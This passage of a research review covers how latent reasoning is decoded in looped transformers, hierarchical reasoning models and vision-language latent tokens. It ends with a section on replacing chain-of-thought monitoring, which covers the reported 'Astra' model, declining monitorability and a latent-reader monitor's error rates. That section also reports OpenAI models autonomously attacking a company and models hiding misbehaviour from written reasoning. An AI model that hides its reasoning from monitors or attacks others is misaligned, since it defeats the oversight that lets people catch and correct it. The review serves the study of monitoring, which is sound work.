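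Position within the loop matters more than which loop it is. Wang and Reid compared lenses for loops 8 and 12 at the same distance from their targets and found them almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. The similarity fell to 0.43 when they shifted the comparison by one loop. A lens can therefore transfer from one loop to another if the researcher matches both the block and the distance to the target.

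The other model, Ouro, repeats 48 layers four times. Its training makes the state at the end of every loop readable by the output layer. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first loop's readings included "boots" and "footwear", and "Italy" appeared in the second. "Italy" was still readable in the third loop, but a linear map from the second loop's middle layers to the third's didn't preserve it. The model seems to turn its result into a form close to output words at the end of each loop, then convert it back in the next loop in a way that a single linear map can't reproduce.

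### Loops that repair themselves

Huginn seems to recompute its answer from the question in each loop, so finding the same word in every loop doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores it. Wang and Reid tested this by cutting off the prelude's output e from loop 8 onwards. The latent answer's median rank was 11 through loop 7, then fell to 2,749 in one loop and soon after to about 40,000, the level of chance. When they instead replaced e with the encoding of a different prompt, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when the replacement began as late as loop 12.

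Editing a single loop can lead researchers to underestimate how much that loop matters. In Ouro, removing one concept's direction during the second loop left all 42 correct answers unchanged, because later loops could restore it. Removing ten directions instead left only six correct. When Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another, the model gave the predicted answer in 38% of trials if they maintained the swap through loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% if they made it in loop 2 alone.

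The J-lens measures effects on the output, so in both looped and ordinary models it can't distinguish a concept that is absent from one that is present but currently has no effect.

### A clearer chain in small models

Sesodia and colleagues chose a task in which every intermediate step has a known answer. The model reads a shuffled list of links that form a circle of 16 numbered nodes. It then has to follow a given number of links from a starting node and give only the final node. For example, following four links from node 3 might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9.

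Linear probes were fitted to the states just before the answer in a small model trained with four layers repeated eight times. On eight-step questions, successive nodes became decodable at roughly one per loop. Models with fewer loops than steps completed several steps in a single loop. By contrast, in an ordinary 32-layer model that also solved the task, the intermediate nodes and the answer to four-step questions became decodable only between layers 26 and 30.

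Patching showed that the looped model uses these states. Sesodia and colleagues replaced the states near the answer with those from a question with the same circle but a different starting node. From the second loop onwards in two training runs, and from the sixth in a third, this always made the model give the other question's answer.

But the state may pass on other information about the original circle besides the decoded node. If it passed on only the node, copying the state into a question with a different circle should make the model continue from that node along the new links. This happened in only one of five training runs.

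The study also suggests why Lu and colleagues found so little in Huginn. The logit lens tracked every step in only one training run for each number of loops, while probes found the steps in most runs on four-step questions. Lu and colleagues didn't use probes. Huginn's training also varied the number of loops, so it may not have learned to assign steps to particular loops.

### Hierarchical reasoning models

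The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles on grids. It keeps two states, a low-level state z_L that changes often and a high-level state z_H that changes less often. In each cycle it updates the first several times and then the second once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the encoded puzzle. The model runs several of these cycles per step, for up to 16 steps, and reads its answer from z_H.

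In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that linear probes could decode from either of the model's two states whether a Sudoku cell broke the row, column or box rule, with 87% to 88% accuracy. Because these are yes-or-no labels, how good that accuracy is depends on how common each label is. Removing the probes' directions changed performance about as much as removing random ones. The model therefore doesn't specifically need those directions, though it could still use the same information from others.

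Replacing whole states was more informative. In mazes, probes could decode from either state whether the current solution contained a valid path. But starting at the fourth step, inserting z_L from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while inserting z_H had little effect until the final output. Probe accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. In Sudoku, z_H seems to hold the developing solution instead, so a state's role can change with the puzzle.

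Rodrigues and Kang also used sparse autoencoders, which break a state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features reduced Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing 50 random ones reduced it by 3.4. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state. But they acknowledge that ranking features by activity may be a poor way to find the important ones.

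### Layers, loops and latent tokens compared

Latent tokens are easier to locate than hidden steps that are layers or loops. An ordinary 60-layer model produces 1,200 hidden states for a 20-token question, so a search through them is more likely to match an expected intermediate result by chance.

Loops give researchers natural points to inspect the hidden state, but each loop overwrites the state at the same position, and the model may rebuild any information they remove. Copies of information in neighbouring latent tokens can also hide the effect of an edit, but researchers can block attention to those tokens one at a time, as Liang and Pan did.

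Training may affect what can be decoded as much as the design does. CODI learns from written solutions, Ouro learns to make every loop's final state readable, and HRM never produces words. The studies also use different tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the three designs. Training an ordinary model, a looped model and a latent-token model on the same circles of nodes would allow a fairer comparison, because researchers would know every intermediate result and could apply the same probes and patches to each model.

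## What do the latent tokens of vision-language models contain?

In most of the vision-language models tested so far, the latent tokens contain little information about the particular image, and the answers barely depend on them. The tokens are meant to serve as intermediate pictures, such as a close-up of the part of an image that a question is about. Models do use them when training makes them necessary, for instance by hiding the part the question is about in the original image.

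### From an image to latent tokens

A vision-language model is a language model with a vision encoder attached. The encoder divides an image into small squares and turns them into vectors called visual tokens, which are the same size as the language model's word embeddings. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open model behind most of the systems discussed here, each visual token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a 1,120 × 840 pixel image becomes 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens. These enter the language model together with the question, and every later position can attend to them.

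Written reasoning forces the model to describe what it sees in words, but some visual details, such as exact shapes and positions, are hard to put into words. Other systems let the model crop or draw on the image with external tools, but this takes time and limits the model to the tools it has. Latent visual reasoning tries to do the same work inside the model. The latent steps work as in Coconut, except that researchers train the vectors to resemble encoded images.

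### Training vectors to act as pictures

The training data usually pairs each question with an intermediate image, such as a crop of the street sign that the question asks about. The vision encoder or a teacher model turns this image into target vectors z*₁ to z*_K, and the model learns to produce latent tokens ẑ₁ to ẑ_K close to them:

L = L_text + γ · (1/K) Σₖ ℓ(ẑₖ, z*ₖ)

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, ℓ measures the distance between two vectors, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. A later stage of reinforcement learning typically drops the second term and rewards correct answers, so the latent tokens no longer have targets.

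The methods differ mainly in their targets. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies Mirage as the first of them. Mirage compresses the features of the intermediate image into a few vectors.

Latent Visual Reasoning (LVR) encodes the full image and takes the targets for its latent tokens from the visual tokens of the relevant region, so the targets keep some context from the rest of the image. While the model learns to match these targets, it receives them as input instead of its own latent tokens, which are all it has at run time.

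Like CODI, Monet uses a teacher. The teacher learns to reason with access to the intermediate images, and its hidden states become the targets for a student that does not see them. During training, the student feeds back its own latent tokens, as it will at inference.

LVR and Monet both learn mainly from crops. A crop contains only information that is already in the original image, so training on crops does little to make the model use the latent tokens.

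### Nearly the same vectors for every image

Latent tokens that describe an image should differ from one image to the next. Li and colleagues compared latent tokens across 100 varied questions for LVR and Monet, and across planning puzzles for Mirage. At each position, the tokens for different questions were very similar, and became more so with each step. Within a single problem, LVR's latent tokens converged by the second step and Monet's by the fifth. Hidden states from written reasoning stayed far more distinct.

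*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* also compared latent tokens with their targets, using 300 questions. It included two more models trained with intermediate images, ILVR and LanteRn. ILVR can produce several blocks of latent tokens, and LanteRn encodes each crop separately. The last column shows how often a question's own target was among the ten targets most similar to its latent tokens, which would happen 3.3% of the time by chance.

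| | Average similarity between latent tokens | Average similarity between targets | Own target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 0.82 | 0.33 | 6.9% |
| LVR | 0.85 | 0.22 | 10.0% |
| LanteRn | 0.98 | 0.60 | 6.3% |
| Monet | 0.91 | 0.96 | 7.0% |

LVR's own target ranked first in 3.3% of cases, about ten times the chance rate, so its latent tokens contain a trace of the right content.

High similarity alone doesn't prove that vectors carry no information, because they can share a large common part and still differ in small, informative ways. Late convergence could also mean that the model has finished its computation. *Render-of-Thought* (2026) suggests this explanation for its own latent tokens, which encode written solutions and also become nearly identical after a certain point.

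Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, tested whether latent tokens respond to the detail that decides the answer. They made small edits to images, such as changing a mug's colour or removing a ball, and kept the question the same. They used 512 pairs of images for each of four kinds of edit. The right answer changed in 81% to 86% of pairs, but LVR changed its answer in only 6% to 13%. Its averaged latent tokens moved by less than 0.0005 in cosine distance, where 0 means no change in direction. The latent tokens can't be the only problem, though, because LVR also had direct access to the edited image and still usually kept its old answer.

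### Asking the latent tokens about the image

Li and colleagues also tested how much information about an image Monet could get from its latent tokens. They saved the latent tokens Monet produced for questions in V*, a benchmark about small details in high-resolution images, and wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the same regions. If the original question asked for the colour of a bag, for example, a new one might ask about its shape. With the image available, Monet answered 23 of the 30 new questions correctly (76.67%). With only the latent tokens, it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question.

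This suggests that the latent tokens hold little usable detail. But 30 questions is a small sample, and Monet never learned to answer without an image, so it might fail to use information the tokens contain. The tokens might also hold only what the original question needed. A linear probe trained on the same vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

In a similar test that kept the question the same, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, blanked out the image and gave the model the latent tokens it had produced with the image present. One model was right 84.5% of the time with the image and 22.8% without it. Adding the latent tokens raised accuracy without the image to 27.6%, which closes 7.8% of the gap. Few examples were suitable for this test, so the estimate is imprecise.

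Vocabulary projection reveals even less. Xiao and colleagues applied it to 376 latent tokens from a version of their model, ReaLVR, and the top token was a left angle bracket every time. This is the first character of the marker that closes the latent stretch, so the model had apparently learned to predict the text that comes next.

A linear probe on the same model's latent tokens could still identify which BLINK benchmark task a question came from, with 99.9% accuracy. The tokens therefore contain information that vocabulary projection misses. But the task is usually obvious from the question's wording, so this result is only weak evidence that the tokens contain anything from the image.

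### Replacing the latent tokens

Li and colleagues replaced every latent token in Monet with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V* and fell from 71.1% to 70.1% on HRBench-4K, another high-resolution benchmark. Replacing Mirage's latent tokens with noise lowered its accuracy from 77.0% to 76.2%. Only vectors close to zero lowered accuracy sharply, to 35.5%, and with them the model started repeating itself.

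*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* tried four uninformative replacements for the latent tokens: zeros, noise, the encoded crop of an unrelated image, and skipping the tokens. On V* and BLINK, each model's accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its original level under at least one replacement. The researchers also supplied the correct target vectors on VisCoT, the dataset of crops that three of the models were mainly trained on.

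| Accuracy on VisCoT | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own latent tokens | 62% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| Crop of an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| No latent tokens | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Correct targets | 63% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

The last row is evidence that poor latent tokens alone don't explain the other results. If the models could use good latent tokens, the correct targets should have helped much more than they did.

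### Data that makes latent tokens useful

The same study then tested whether the crops were the cause. It retrained LanteRn on images with the relevant region hidden, so that only the target vectors contained what the model needed. It also built a more realistic task with shapes like Tetris pieces. The model sees a piece before and after a rotation and must choose the picture showing another piece rotated in the same way. The intermediate image shows the rotation, which the model can't copy from the question. For comparison, another model learned each task with meaningless placeholders instead of latent tokens.

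| LanteRn's accuracy with | Ordinary images | Hidden region | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct targets | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Model's own latent tokens | – | – | 33% |
| Unrelated intermediate image | 78% | 61% | 30% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Placeholders, trained separately | 79% | 59% | 34% |

With ordinary images, the contents of the latent positions made no difference to accuracy. In the other two columns, replacing the correct targets lowered accuracy by 14 to 61 percentage points, so the model had learned to rely on those targets.

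But the model couldn't produce useful latent tokens itself. On the rotation task, it scored 33% with its own tokens, barely above the 25% expected from guessing and no better than the model with placeholders. The experiment therefore shows only that a vision-language model can use an informative intermediate image when someone supplies it.

ReaLVR tries to improve the latent tokens a model generates for itself. During reinforcement learning, an extra loss pulls them towards the average visual token of the relevant region and away from those of other images. In Xiao and colleagues' image-editing test, ReaLVR's latent tokens moved by 0.13 to 0.34, far more than LVR's. Replacing the eight latent tokens to which the answer attended most lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59, compared with a drop of only 4 points in LVR. ReaLVR's answers therefore depend more on the latent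 tokens than LVR's do, though most of the probability remains after the replacement.

### Slots, markers and format

Models with latent tokens often score higher than models without them, and it is unclear why if the contents of those tokens matter so little. To find the cause, Guo and colleagues separately tested three parts of the latent stretch: the slots (the latent vectors themselves), the two boundary markers around them, and the format (the presence, position and length of the stretch).

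MVH was designed to give its latent tokens the best chance of holding visual content. Its 20 training targets are an average of the whole image, averages of nine regions in a 3 × 3 grid, and ten vectors chosen for relevance to the question. MVH's latent tokens varied more between images than those of ILVR and Monet, and it was more accurate than both.

The slots still mattered little. Replacing their contents changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points across two training stages each of MVH, ILVR and Monet. Guo and colleagues also inserted slots from one question while the model answered another. The model gave the answer to the question the slots came from in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, which is what we would expect if the swap transferred nothing. A model that ignored the swap would give that answer about 10% of the time, assuming it gets about 30% of questions wrong and its errors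 are spread evenly over three wrong options. Random guessing would give 25%, but that baseline is too high because these models usually answer correctly.

The markers were more important. Guo and colleagues picked out the questions that a model answered correctly with its latent stretch but incorrectly without it. When they kept the markers and removed the slots, the model still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly in most of the MVH and ILVR settings. Monet after reinforcement learning was an exception. Some of these questions may be close calls, where any small change to the input flips the answer, which would inflate the share. Even so, most of the benefit in these settings doesn't seem to depend on the slots.

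Setting the markers' embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by 58.5 points in MVH and 65.1 points in ILVR after their first training stages. The models then often got stuck opening one latent stretch after another. The drop therefore shows that the markers control when the model enters and leaves latent mode, but it isn't evidence that they store anything about the image. In Monet and the later stage of ILVR, the same change lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so models with similar accuracy can use the latent stretch in very different ways.

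The stretch may also help by focusing attention, though the benefit may not depend on focusing on the right region. In MVH and ILVR, the late layers attend to a narrower part of the image at latent positions than when the model writes the answer. Imposing this attention pattern on the model affected its answers, but it was not reliably better than imposing equally narrow attention to a random location.

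### Why similarity to image embeddings is weak evidence

Researchers sometimes take the closeness of latent tokens to visual tokens as evidence that latent tokens hold visual content. In *UniVLR*, for example, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) plotted their model's hidden states and found that the latent tokens overlapped with image tokens and were separate from text tokens.

The training loss rewards similarity between latent tokens and their target vectors. A model could achieve this by always producing the average of all target vectors, which would be fairly similar to most images without describing any particular one. Guo and colleagues found that, of all the settings they compared, the first stage of ILVR had the latent tokens closest to visual tokens, yet replacing the contents of those latent tokens hardly affected its accuracy. A more informative test is whether a latent token is closer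 to its own target than to the targets of other images, and the four models in the earlier comparison mostly failed it.

*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) has better evidence that latent tokens can contain visual information. Covering parts of an image affected its model's latent tokens most when those parts were relevant to the question. The latent tokens were also more sensitive to permutations of the images than of the text. However, the model may not use the latent tokens to produce its answer.

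### UniVLR and the case for used content

UniVLR provides some evidence that a model uses the contents of its latent tokens. Most earlier systems mix latent tokens with written reasoning. UniVLR instead renders the written steps as an image, places them next to the crops or diagrams, and trains its latent tokens to match the encoded result. At run time it produces 12 latent tokens and then writes only the answer, so the answer can't rely on written reasoning instead of the latent tokens.

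Every change that Jiang and colleagues made to the latent tokens lowered accuracy on HRBench. Setting the tokens to zero reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% on the multi-object part of HRBench-8K. Replacing the other latent tokens with copies of the first reduced it from 78.8% to 73.0% on the single-object part. Repetition is the more convincing test because it uses a vector that the model itself produced.

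These drops are modest, amounting to five or six of the 100 questions in each part. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has no latent tokens, scores 80.3% on the single-object questions, more than UniVLR does with its latent tokens intact. Some of the drop after repetition may therefore come from disrupting a model that relies on varied latent tokens, rather than from losing information about the image.

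Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, also tested UniVLR. They replaced its latent tokens with tokens from a blank image, tokens from a question with a different answer, or noise of matching size. Accuracy changed by at most 0.5 percentage points, which conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' conclusion. Both tests used UniVLR, so different training can't explain the conflict. The kind of replacement might explain it, since Jiang and colleagues used zeros and repeated vectors, which are less like normal latent tokens than tokens from another question are. Running both sets of replacements on the same questions would settle this.

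The other results conflict less than they seem to. LVR, Monet and LanteRn learned from crops that contained no information beyond the original image, and their answers didn't depend even on the correct targets. LanteRn did use the targets when they held information it couldn't get elsewhere.

### Closing the other routes

Latent tokens are also easy to bypass because the question's hidden states already contain much of the image's information. Park and colleagues stopped Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a middle layer and passed only some of its hidden states to the remaining layers. Accuracy was 75.9% with the states for both image and question, 75.4% with the question's states alone, and 35.6% with the question's states alone when the model had read the question without the image. A model can therefore answer most questions without attending back to either the visual tokens or the latent ones.

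Their system, CVRR, makes this state the only route from the image to the answer. It takes the question's hidden states from the middle of the model and passes them through one layer repeatedly, each time with access to the image. It then discards the visual tokens and everything else computed from the image, so the final layers can use only the updated states to produce the answer.

CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, slightly above the original model's 79.6%. Swapping in the state from another example reduced its score to 14.0%, and noise reduced it to 35.6%. When Park and colleagues retrained six older systems, including LVR, Monet and UniVLR, with the same restriction, none scored above 39.8%. That is close to what a model can score without the image, so their latent tokens conveyed almost nothing about the image.

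A further test paired similar images that have the same question but different answers. Giving the model the state from the other image lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%, well below the 50.0% it reached with no image information. The answers therefore tended to follow the inserted state, which is good evidence that the model uses the state's visual content. However, CVRR's states come from the question's own hidden states and are not intermediate pictures, and nobody has decoded what each round of updating adds.

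*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar restriction, but only in the first stage of training. The question and answer can't attend to the image directly, so visual information has to pass through the latent tokens. The second stage restores normal access, which could allow the model to bypass the latent tokens again.

### Decoding into words and regions

A decoder can show what latent tokens contain more directly than a similarity score. *CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to reason in three latent tokens, with a small language model as the decoder. As in SIM-CoT, the decoder learns to write a reasoning step from each latent token, but it writes the next step rather than the current one. Two more losses tie each latent token to the decoder's hidden state for an earlier written step and make it easier to predict the next latent token. On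 four benchmarks, the three losses together raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 74.8%. As with SIM-CoT, this gain doesn't show that the answer depends on the decoded steps.

Hu and colleagues show decoded text for two problems. In one, the text describes the green slices in a grid of circles row by row and then works out the missing pattern. In the other, the text splits a number shown as blocks into its place values and adds them. The decoder receives neither the image nor the question, so any details of the picture in the text must come from the latent tokens unless the decoder guessed them. But two examples can't show how often the text is right, and Hu and colleagues report no test in which they replaced the latent tokens.

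Other latent tokens decode into parts of the image. *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that writes its reasoning as text and inserts a special token wherever it refers to a region. A decoder turns the hidden state at that token into a mask marking the region's exact pixels. When the model counts objects, it can produce one mask per object, so a person can check whether it skipped an object or counted one twice. The training data pairs reasoning with correct masks, so this decoder has a clear standard of accuracy, unlike decoders for imagined pictures.

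A mask shows where an object is but not what the model concluded about it. The model doesn't receive the mask or the cropped region as input for its next step, so a correct mask doesn't guarantee that the following sentence relies on that region. To test this, researchers could replace the hidden state for one region with the hidden state for another and check whether the later text changes to match.

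Li and colleagues put the intermediate images into words instead. They trained their system, CapImagine, on captions that describe what each crop or marked-up image shows. It scored 85.9% on V*, compared with 83.3% for Monet. When a single placeholder replaced each caption in training, the score was 82.7%. When another model rewrote CapImagine's reasoning to support a wrong conclusion, accuracy fell to 22.5%. This test is harsher than replacing latent tokens with a fixed vector, because the new text supports a wrong answer, but it shows that the written descriptions can determine the answer. Comparable swaps of latent tokens did not show this for Monet, ILVR or MVH.

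## Can decoding take the place of written reasoning for monitoring?

Decoding can't yet take the place of written reasoning. Researchers can predict the answers of small arithmetic models from their latent tokens with little compute and a known error rate. But people who oversee models want to read the steps behind an answer, and the answer reveals little about them. The issue drew wide attention in September 2026, after press reports about the design of OpenAI's model Astra.

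### Why people read written reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Actions alone can be ambiguous. An agent that deletes a log file might be freeing disk space or hiding a mistake, and its written reasoning may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading written reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

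Written reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the monitoring of written reasoning imperfect and possibly fragile. Its value may depend on the limited depth of ordinary models, which forces them to write out much of their reasoning on hard tasks. A model with latent tokens or loops can do more of that reasoning without writing it out. Overseers would then depend on a decoder, which makes its own errors and usually has to be fitted to the model.

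For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, until interpretability methods provide similar insight, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning, all else equal. The Forum, an industry body, judges that interpretability methods "do not yet meet this bar".

### What is known about Astra

The Information reported on 1 September, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. According to Hashim, the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development.

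OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and takes the figure to suggest that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues also said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details later. A week after the report, Raschka (2026) still treated the architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

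The decline in monitorability is better established, because OpenAI reported it in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When Astra misbehaves in tests, its written reasoning contains less evidence of the misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI warned that similar declines in future models would significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including methods that monitor activations. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes these passages and a line from Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026): "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing."

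Critics objected to recurrent depth even in small amounts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability.

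Researchers at OpenAI replied that architecture wasn't the main problem. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for other reasons. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 paper, attributed the decline to a jump in model intelligence. He added that the monitors OpenAI uses in practice are given actions as well as reasoning, and that they still work reliably.

Pachocki's figure gives critics only limited reassurance. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 didn't disclose how many layers the model has, so outsiders don't know what twice its depth would be. Better training could also let a model do more within the same depth.

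### Better prediction, less writing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, partly supports the company's explanation. The researchers found that models reason better without writing when their base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

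exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. One plausible reason for the link is that good prediction sometimes requires steps the model doesn't write down, as when it gets from Dallas to Austin without writing "Texas".

Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning, so the finding doesn't rule out that recurrent depth contributes. OpenAI's researchers found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

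*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that gains in capability alone can't explain the size of the decline in Astra. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with written reasoning turned off. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on all leading labs to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

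If the link with perplexity holds, overseers will need methods besides reading visible reasoning, even for models without loops or latent tokens. AISI judges in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that such methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### A reader that predicts the answer

The Calibrated Latent Reader (CLR) is an attempt to monitor latent tokens with little compute. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on the released CODI models in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*. CLR is a transformer with four layers and 17 million parameters. It receives the latent tokens produced so far, a question and a list of possible answers, but not the original problem.

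In the main task, CLR has to pick out the model's eventual answer from four numbers. The wrong options come from altered runs of the same problem, the reference solution and other problems. CLR compares each option with the latent tokens separately, then gives option j a score

ℓⱼ = g(vⱼ, rₜ, νⱼ)

Here vⱼ is CLR's internal representation of the option, rₜ is the latest latent token, νⱼ is a set of numerical features of the option, and g is a small neural network. A softmax turns the four scores into probabilities. The same reader also predicts whether the model will answer correctly, whether it would answer correctly if it stopped immediately, and whether a given number appears in the reference solution.

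| Accuracy | Final answer, GPT-2 | Final answer, Llama | Number in solution, GPT-2 | Number in solution, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 35.9% | 39.1% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Linear probe | 53.4% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Two-layer probe | 58.6% | 58.9% | 68.3% | 62.7% |
| Attention probe | 65.4% | 57.8% | 72.0% | 66.6% |
| LatentQA reader, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.8% | – | 76.3% | – |
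| CLR | 76.1% | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.2% |

The first row exceeds 25% on final answers because the options contain clues. The latent tokens therefore add about 40 percentage points on GPT-2 and 33 on Llama. Simpler probes did slightly better than CLR at predicting whether the model would be correct.

These figures average over all latent positions. On GPT-2, CLR's accuracy on final answers was 63% at the first position and about 80% at the last. CLR, like other trained readers, could be finishing the calculation itself, so these results don't show that the model has already worked out its answer. This distinction doesn't matter for a monitor that only has to predict the answer.

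CLR used 437 to 648 times fewer arithmetic operations per query than the LatentQA reader. But on GPT-2, one query still takes 0.6 to 0.9 times as much computation as one of CODI's latent steps, so reading every step would add considerably to the computation needed to run such a small model.

Wang and colleagues moved CLR from one CODI model to the other by keeping the reader fixed and training only an adapter for its input. With 100 or 300 labelled examples, this worked better in both directions than training CLR or a two-layer probe from scratch. However, both models learned the same kind of arithmetic by the same method, so this is a fairly easy case.

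### Conformal calibration

A reader's probabilities may be too confident. Conformal calibration deals with this by giving a set of answers that contains the target answer at a chosen rate. In the main task, the target is the answer the model goes on to give, whether or not it is correct.

The method needs n problems that weren't used to train the reader. For each, the researchers let the model finish and calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the reader gave to the model's actual answer. They sort the scores from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate they will accept. For a new problem, they keep every option for which 1 minus the reader's probability is no higher than the threshold.

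Suppose there are nine calibration problems and the acceptable error rate is 20%. The reader gave the model's actual answers these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10

The scores are therefore 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The threshold is the eighth, 0.70, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. An option stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.30. On the crossword problem, the reader's probabilities might be 0.55 for 70, 0.32 for 40, 0.08 for 30 and 0.05 for 140, so the set would be {70, 40}.

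If the new problem comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the lowest eight, so the set contains the model's answer at least 80% of the time. A stricter target, such as a 5% error rate, needs more data. The formula then requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the method has to keep all four options.

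Wang and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage on GPT-2, meaning that the sets should contain the model's answer 90% of the time. CLR's sets reached 91.6% and averaged 1.49 options, compared with 2.16 for the two-layer probe at similar coverage. Coverage also stayed within five percentage points of 90% in 32 tests on other collections of word problems, other latent steps and the other CODI model. The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to such changes, so we can't infer from these results how CLR would perform outside arithmetic.

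The guarantee is also an average over problems, so coverage could be much lower on unusual problems, which may be the most important ones to monitor. If 5% of problems were unusual, a reader could cover only half of those and 92% of the rest and still reach about 90% overall.

### What the answer leaves out

In the pens example, the model could reach 29 by computing 24 + 5 or 30 − 1. A perfect answer predictor would output 29 either way. CLR's question about numbers in the solution doesn't show which calculation the model used, because its labels come from the reference solution and not from what the model did.

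CLR's predictions of success are also of little use for judging a particular line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues added noise to CODI's latent tokens to create up to 16 versions of its reasoning on each problem. CLR predicted fairly well which problems the model would solve, but its ranking of versions for the same problem correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with their actual chances of success. None of the 90 ways they tried of using CLR and similar readers to choose a version beat the original model's 42.3% accuracy, although at least one of 16 versions was right on 53.3% of problems.

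Predicting a model's final answer mainly gives an overseer some extra time, since the answer will soon be visible. Written reasoning can also show why the model is about to act, which a monitor may be unable to infer from the action.

### What a usable monitor needs

One requirement for monitoring is a known error rate, and CLR comes closest to meeting it. In another experiment, one copy of Qwen3-4B passed internal states to a second copy and publicly announced a conclusion. CLR checked whether the facts in those states matched the announcement. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, CLR flagged 5.07% of normal messages and 93.1% of messages in which the researchers had changed a fact.

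Even with these rates, the monitor could be hard to use when misconduct is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 messages were bad, it would catch about 9 and raise about 500 false alarms. At the threshold for 1% false alarms, where CLR detected 83.9%, it would catch about 8 and raise about 100. Calibrating on normal messages also guarantees only the false-alarm rate, so researchers need realistic examples of bad messages to estimate how many the monitor misses.

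Verbalisers have no comparable guarantee. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used verbalised descriptions as leads and then looked for other evidence.

A monitor also has to handle content that nobody anticipated, but CLR can only choose among the options it receives. Rewording its questions lowered its accuracy on final answers from 76.1% to 72.4% on GPT-2. When the researchers asked it directly whether a message supported the announced conclusion, it did no better than chance. The audit worked because they broke the check into 16 questions about known facts, and an overseer looking for an unexpected plan would have no such list. Verbalisers can describe things that aren't on a list, but their descriptions also include made-up details.

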